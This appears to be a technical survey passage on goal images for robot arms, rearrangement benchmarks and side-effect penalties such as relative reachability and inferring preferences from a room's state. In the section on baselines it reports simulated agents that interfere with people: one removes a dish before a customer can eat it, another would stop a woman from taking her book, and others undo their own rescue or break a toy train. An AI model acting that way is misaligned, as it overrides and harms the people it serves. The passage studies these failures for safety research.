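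### Edited goals in dim light

*GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added edited goal images to policies that already followed written instructions. The editing software draws one goal image before the robot starts, and the policy uses it throughout. To keep the goal image close to the scene, the software blends in the structure of the camera image during the first quarter of the drawing process. Without this step, minor objects tended to fade and the brightness shifted.

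The policy receives the difference between the encoded goal and the encoded current image, so anything the encoder represents identically in both images cancels out. This difference passes through a layer whose weights start at zero, and the policy gradually learns to use it.

The researchers tested a real arm in normal light and in dim light:

| Task | Normal light: no goal image | Normal light: edited goal | Dim light: no goal image | Dim light: edited goal |
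|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 56.7% | 71.7% | 33.3% | 51.7% |
| Put an object in a basket | 36.7% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% |

Fang and colleagues say the improvement is more pronounced in dim light. They report 30 attempts per result, although 71.7% and 51.7% of 30 are not whole numbers. With the two tasks combined, chance alone would produce an improvement this large in dim light about one time in ten, and the evidence that the improvement is larger in dim light than in normal light is even weaker. The version with edited goals also had extra training.

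The editor always started from the dim view, so these trials don't show how much a matching goal image helps. A comparison with a bright goal image in the same dim room would show this. Even with edited goals, the policy did worse in dim light on both tasks, presumably because the objects were also harder to see.

The results in simulation are mixed. For a policy called CogACT, edited goals added 6.0 percentage points in ordinary scenes and 13.4 in scenes with altered lighting, backgrounds, textures and distractors. Most of the extra benefit came from opening and closing drawers. For the other two policies, the benefit was smaller in the altered scenes than in the ordinary ones.

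A poor edit can be worse than no goal image. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, a policy called OpenVLA succeeded 76.5% of the time without goal images and 81.2% with the researchers' own edits. With goal images from SuSIE's editor, it averaged 47.0%, even though it still received the written instruction. Unlike the adapted Octo policy, this one had apparently learned to depend on its goal images.

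### What an edited picture still demands

Goal images made by editing the current view match the surroundings best, because the wall, the light, the camera position and any bystander that stays still are already the same. A person walking past is harder to handle, because the image shows them where they were when the editing started.

A goal image made by software still specifies the arm's pose, because the editor has to draw the arm somewhere. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* takes its training goals from the moment the gripper releases the object, so its pictures will tend to show the arm beside the mug, even if the user doesn't want it there. The editor can also change the arm instead of the object, as SGE-Goal did in one failure where the block stayed in place.

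When a mug moves, its shadow moves with it, often beyond the edges of the marked regions. SGE-Goal's penalty counts this correct change as an error and encourages the model to leave the old shadow in place, which would give the robot a goal image it can't reproduce. The evaluator scores brightness and colour but not shadows specifically, so the correlations don't show whether this matters.

Like a photograph, the edited picture fixes the mug's exact position and the angle of its handle, but here the editor determines both.

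With VerifLM, Chen and colleagues keep much less of the picture. They estimate the three-dimensional poses of two objects in the edited image, such as a mug and a plate, and retain only the pose of one relative to the other:

$$T_{\text{relative}} = T_{\text{plate}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{mug}}.$$

The relative pose leaves out the lighting, the bystanders and the arm. A shift in the camera also cancels out because it affects both poses equally. But mistakes in how the editor drew the two objects remain, along with errors in estimating their poses. When the researchers used the relative pose directly, it met the task's requirements in 84 of 216 simulated trials. The total rose to 160 when they also tried nearby poses in a physics simulator and rejected those that failed its checks. The unchecked pose was adequate in 19 of 24 trials of placing a mug on a plate, where the handle can point any way, but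 in none of the 24 trials of fitting two plates into the slots of a stand.

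## What happens to objects left out of the goal

VerifLM's relative pose, like a goal mask that includes only the mug, gives the robot no reason to push the book out of line, but also no reason to keep it on the desk. A photograph of the whole scene over-specifies the goal, but it does show that the book should stay on the desk.

### Change, keep or ignore

Suppose the book lies close to the straight path between the mug and the coaster. The book is now at position 0, and in the photograph it is 10 cm to the right. One direct push would bring the mug to the coaster but send the book 30 cm to the left, over the edge of the desk. A detour around the book takes two pushes. To favor quick plans, each push adds a penalty of 10 points. The mug's weight is 1 and the book's is 6, as before. The lamp adds the same amount to every plan, so this example omits it.

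The person can give the robot one of three instructions about the book. The lowest cost under each is in bold:

| Plan | Match the photograph | Ignore the book | Keep the book where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Push directly, knocking the book off | 9,610 | **10** | 5,410 |
| Take the detour | 620 | 20 | **20** |
| Take the detour, then move the book to match the photograph | **30** | 30 | 630 |

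A planner that matches the photograph leaves the book crooked, and one that ignores the book knocks it off to save a push. The woman gets what she wants only if the planner is told to keep the book in place. Without the penalty for pushes, a planner that ignores the book would give every plan that places the mug a penalty of 0, so what happened to the book would be left to chance.

The general form of this cost has two sums:

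$$C(s)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{change}} w_i\,(s_i-g_i)^2+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{keep}} w_i\,(s_i-s^0_i)^2,$$

where $s^0$ is the state in which the robot found the desk. Ignored entries appear in neither sum. A mask of ones and zeros, like those in GS-HER, can't express this, because a zero leaves the entry free to take any value. The robot also needs a record of the starting scene. A goal image edited from the first camera view provides one, as long as the software doesn't later redraw it with the book on the floor.

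### Objects that are in the way

Keeping everything in place can be too strict. If the book is lying on the coaster, the robot has to move it, say by 10 cm. That adds 600 points, more than the 400 for leaving the mug where it is, so the planner does nothing. With a weight of 3 instead of 6, clearing the coaster and placing the mug would add 320 points, including those for the two pushes, so the planner would go ahead.

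How far an object moves is a crude measure of harm, since sliding a book 30 cm along a desk may not matter while pushing it 5 cm over the edge does. *Planning for Complex Non prehensile Manipulation Among Movable Objects* (2023) covers problems in which a robot may rearrange certain objects to finish its task. The designer lists these movable objects in advance and can limit how the robot may handle each one. Such limits could allow the robot to slide the book but not to tip it or push it over the edge. The paper's planner solved at least twice as many problems as the methods it was compared with.

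Some systems that take goal images place fewer constraints on objects outside the goal. *VIMA* (2022) includes a task in which a distractor may occupy the spot where a target object belongs, so the robot has to move it first. Success depends only on the target objects, so the distractor can end up anywhere. In a second version, the robot must then restore the original arrangement, so it has to remember the starting scene.

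The system in Tang and Sukhatme's *Selective Object Rearrangement in Clutter* (2023) chooses which object to move, then whether to push or grasp it, and finally where to put it. Starting from a cluttered table, it rearranges the objects that need it and discards others. Discarding objects is sensible when clearing a table, but it shows the danger of erasing the book from the goal image, since a robot may treat an object's absence as an instruction to remove it.

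### How rearrangement benchmarks score disturbed objects

Early research on household rearrangement considered objects left out of the goal. In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a standard task in which a robot brings a room into a specified state. The goal can take several forms, including a picture, a description or a set of object positions. They recommended scoring the percentage of relevant objects that end up where they should, with a tolerance suited to each object. For example, a book might go anywhere on a table, while a flower has to go into a narrow vase.

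To score above zero, the robot must also pass a "do no harm" test on the rest of the scene. In its simplest form, the test compares the final position of every other object with its starting position, so the robot must leave those objects where they were, regardless of where the goal picture shows them. Batra and colleagues add that designers can relax the test for objects that may move, or limit the forces that objects experience.

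Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Room Rearrangement*, turned the proposal into a benchmark called RoomR, with 6,000 tasks in 120 simulated rooms. The software moves or opens up to five objects, and the robot has to restore the room. Let $M_{\text{start}}$ be the set of objects out of place at the start and $M_{\text{end}}$ the set out of place at the end. The main score is

$$\text{FixedStrict}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } M_{\text{end}} \text{ contains an object that was not in } M_{\text{start}}\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{|M_{\text{end}}|}{|M_{\text{start}}|} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

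A robot that restores three of four objects scores 75%, but if it also displaces a vase that was in the right place, it scores 0.

In the easier version of the task, the robot sees two images at every step, one of the room as it is and one of the same view as it should be. Weihs and colleagues report these averages for rooms that the robots had not seen in training:

| Robot | Rooms fully restored | FixedStrict | Remaining mismatch | Objects moved |
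|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward | 1.1% | 5.3% | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Trained by imitation | 2.8% | 6.3% | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Trained by imitation, with a map | 3.2% | 8.9% | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| Scripted expert with full information | 83.4% | 91.2% | 0.09 | 2.3 |

The remaining mismatch is measured as a fraction of the starting mismatch, so a robot that did nothing would score 1. On average, both robots trained by imitation left the rooms further from the goal than they found them. They may have moved objects that were already in place or moved the right objects to worse places, but the published averages don't separate these errors.

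Clumsy movements probably mattered little, because the simulator blocked any movement that would cause a collision and put a held object exactly where it belonged if the robot could see that spot from within 1.5 metres. A real robot arm working on a desk could do damage in more ways.

RoomR also can't test for over-specification, because the robot is supposed to undo every difference between the two scenes. If a book hasn't moved, matching the goal image means leaving the book where it is. The benchmark penalises a robot for disturbing objects that should stay in place, but it never includes an object that differs from the goal image and should still be left alone.

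Scores rose after 2021. *Simple but Effective* (2021) raised FixedStrict from 9% to 17% in the easier version by using CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions. *SplatR* (2024) compares methods for a harder version, in which the robot explores the tidy room beforehand and has to remember it. One version of TIDEE reached 28.9% and fully restored 11.7% of the rooms. Another method, MaSS, reached 16.6%, but on average it displaced slightly more objects than it restored, leaving 1.02 times as many misplaced as at the start.

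More recent work has changed both the method and the task. In *Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement* (2025), the robot tries an action and then judges whether the scene is closer to the goal. This suits a benchmark where every difference is a mistake, but on the woman's desk the robot would judge pushing the book out of line to be progress. *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (2026) extends rearrangement to furniture in whole rooms, using a robot that relies on its own camera images.

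### Counting the bystanders that robots move

It is hard to find a direct count of how often robot arms given goal images displace objects left out of the goal. The trials with photographs and sketches recorded excessive retrying, which sometimes knocked objects off the table, but not the number of objects displaced. The closest measurements come from robots that follow written instructions.

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in a different paper that is also called *Beyond Task Success*, measured how far each distractor ended up from its starting position in a set of simulated tasks. The policies with high success rates differed greatly in how much they disturbed:

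| Policy | Success rate | Average displacement of distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0% | 0.011 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 0.211 |
| X-VLA | 95.8% | 0.220 |
| FastWAM | 95.3% | 0.212 |

Cosmos Policy and π0.5 have almost the same success rate, but distractors moved about 19 times as far with π0.5. Success rate is therefore a poor measure of what happens to the rest of the scene.

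Cosmos Policy predicts future images along with its actions, and Mai, Zhu and Do suggest that predicting the outcome helps a robot leave other objects alone. A predicted image that shows those objects still in place might work like an edited goal image. But VLA-JEPA and FastWAM both use prediction only during training, and their results differ widely. The policies also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of prediction.

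*ManipScope* (2026) examined 7,757 failed attempts by ten trained policies, in scenes where the robot had to select one of several objects. In 88.3% of the failures, at least one distractor moved more than 5 cm. In 37.2%, a distractor moved that far and the target did not, and in 51.1% both did. The records don't show whether the robot grasped a distractor by mistake or bumped it. Because they cover only failures, in scenes designed to make the robot choose, they don't give a rate for ordinary work.

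A low count can also be misleading if the robot hardly does anything. The reward-trained robot in RoomR moved only 0.3 objects per room, so it had little chance to cause damage. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, therefore includes a safety rate for only the attempts in which the robot touched a relevant object. It also reports irreversible violations separately, which would distinguish a fallen glass from a crooked book.

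### Penalising lost options

That distinction is the basis of a general penalty for side effects, one that doesn't require anyone to list the objects to protect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure damage by how many states the robot can no longer reach. They write $R(x;y)$ for how easily it can get from state $x$ to state $y$. If the best route takes $N$ steps, and actions have predictable results, then

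$$R(x;y)=\gamma_r^{\,N},$$

where $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If no route exists, $R(x;y)$ is 0. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, which represents what the world would be like without the robot's interference:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The penalty $d$ is the average loss of reachability over all states $\mathcal S$, and gains don't cancel out losses. The robot's total reward is its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

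Suppose the book can be straight, crooked or on the floor. One push can turn it either way or knock it off, and the arm can't pick it up again. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, the values of $R$ are:

| Book's current state | To straight | To crooked | To the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (the baseline) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Crooked | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| On the floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Making the book crooked gives a penalty of $0.01/3\approx0.003$, and knocking it off gives $1.99/3\approx0.66$. If a shortcut saves a push worth 10 points, a $\beta$ of just over 15 is enough to stop the robot from knocking the book off, but $\beta$ would have to exceed 3,000 to stop it from making the book crooked. With $\gamma_r=1$, making the book crooked has no penalty, because the robot can always straighten it.

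Relative reachability would therefore protect the book from a fall but would do little to prevent a nudge. It also wouldn't correct an over-specified photograph, so it could supplement a goal mask but not replace one. With $\beta$ at 300, the highest value that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the robot would lose 1 point for making the book crooked but avoid losing 600 by matching the photograph.

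The choice of baseline matters when other things in the room can change. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting state is the simplest, but it can turn the robot against other people. If the woman takes the book away to read, the robot loses access to every state with the book on the desk, so it has a reason to stop her. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a robot with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.
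- The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing from the start. The woman would have taken the book anyway, so there is no penalty. But this baseline can lead the robot to undo its own work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back because the vase would have broken without the robot.
- The stepwise baseline asks what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, the software also simulates what follows from each alternative. Relative reachability with this baseline avoided both faults.

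These tests took place in small grid worlds, where software can compute the routes between all pairs of states. That isn't practical for a real desk. Doing nothing isn't always a safe comparison either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so a penalty for outcomes worse than the crash wouldn't count spilled coffee.

### Reading preferences from the room

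A penalty based only on lost options doesn't reflect whether anyone wants the book straight, but the state of the room may provide some evidence. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a visitor who finds a house of cards and knows not to knock it down, because someone must have taken a lot of trouble to build it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It assumes that a person has been acting in the room for some time and has usually, though not always, chosen actions that suit her preferences. Write $\theta$ for a list of weights describing what she values and $s_0$ for the state in which the robot finds the room. The algorithm looks for the $\theta$ that makes this state most probable:

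$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta).$$

If an unbroken vase stands where people often walk, a person who didn't care about it would probably have broken it by now. The algorithm concludes that she values it. The robot then acts on a combination of these inferred preferences and its instructions,

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{person}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{task}},$$

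where $\lambda$ sets how much the instructions count.

Shah and colleagues compared inferring preferences with relative reachability and with a rule that penalises any change from the starting state, which is much like the instruction to keep the book where it is. All three methods protected the vase. When they added a moving toy train, the rule against change made the robot break the train to stop it from changing position, while the other two methods left it running. In another test, the train needed a new battery that the robot's instructions didn't mention. Only the robot that inferred preferences supplied it, because the other two methods treated using up a battery as a side effect.

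After photographing her desk, the woman straightened the book. If the algorithm treats the photographed desk as the earlier state and the present desk as $s_0$, it can infer that she prefers the book straight. But she also took the mug off the coaster, so by the same reasoning it would infer that she prefers the mug off. The instruction to move the mug has to outweigh that inference, and if the instruction is the whole photograph, it may also outweigh the evidence about the book. With a goal mask that covers only the mug, the robot could place the mug and leave the book straight.

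The evidence can also be misleading. The catalogue photographer's book may be straight only because she has not arranged it yet. Shah and colleagues also found that the algorithm inferred nothing about a vase far from the person's usual route. The person would have left it unbroken whether or not she cared about it, so the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it also considered histories in which she passed the vase, and it avoided the vase.

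Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with other changes in a room, because it takes its evidence from the starting state. The toy train didn't reveal this problem because the algorithm put no weight on the train's position. A book that the woman picks up during the task would be a harder test, because the algorithm may already have inferred that she wants it on the desk.

The 2019 algorithm also needs a complete list of possible states, hand-written features and a correct model of how actions change the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a 2021 follow-up, extends the idea beyond grid worlds by using a learned encoder.
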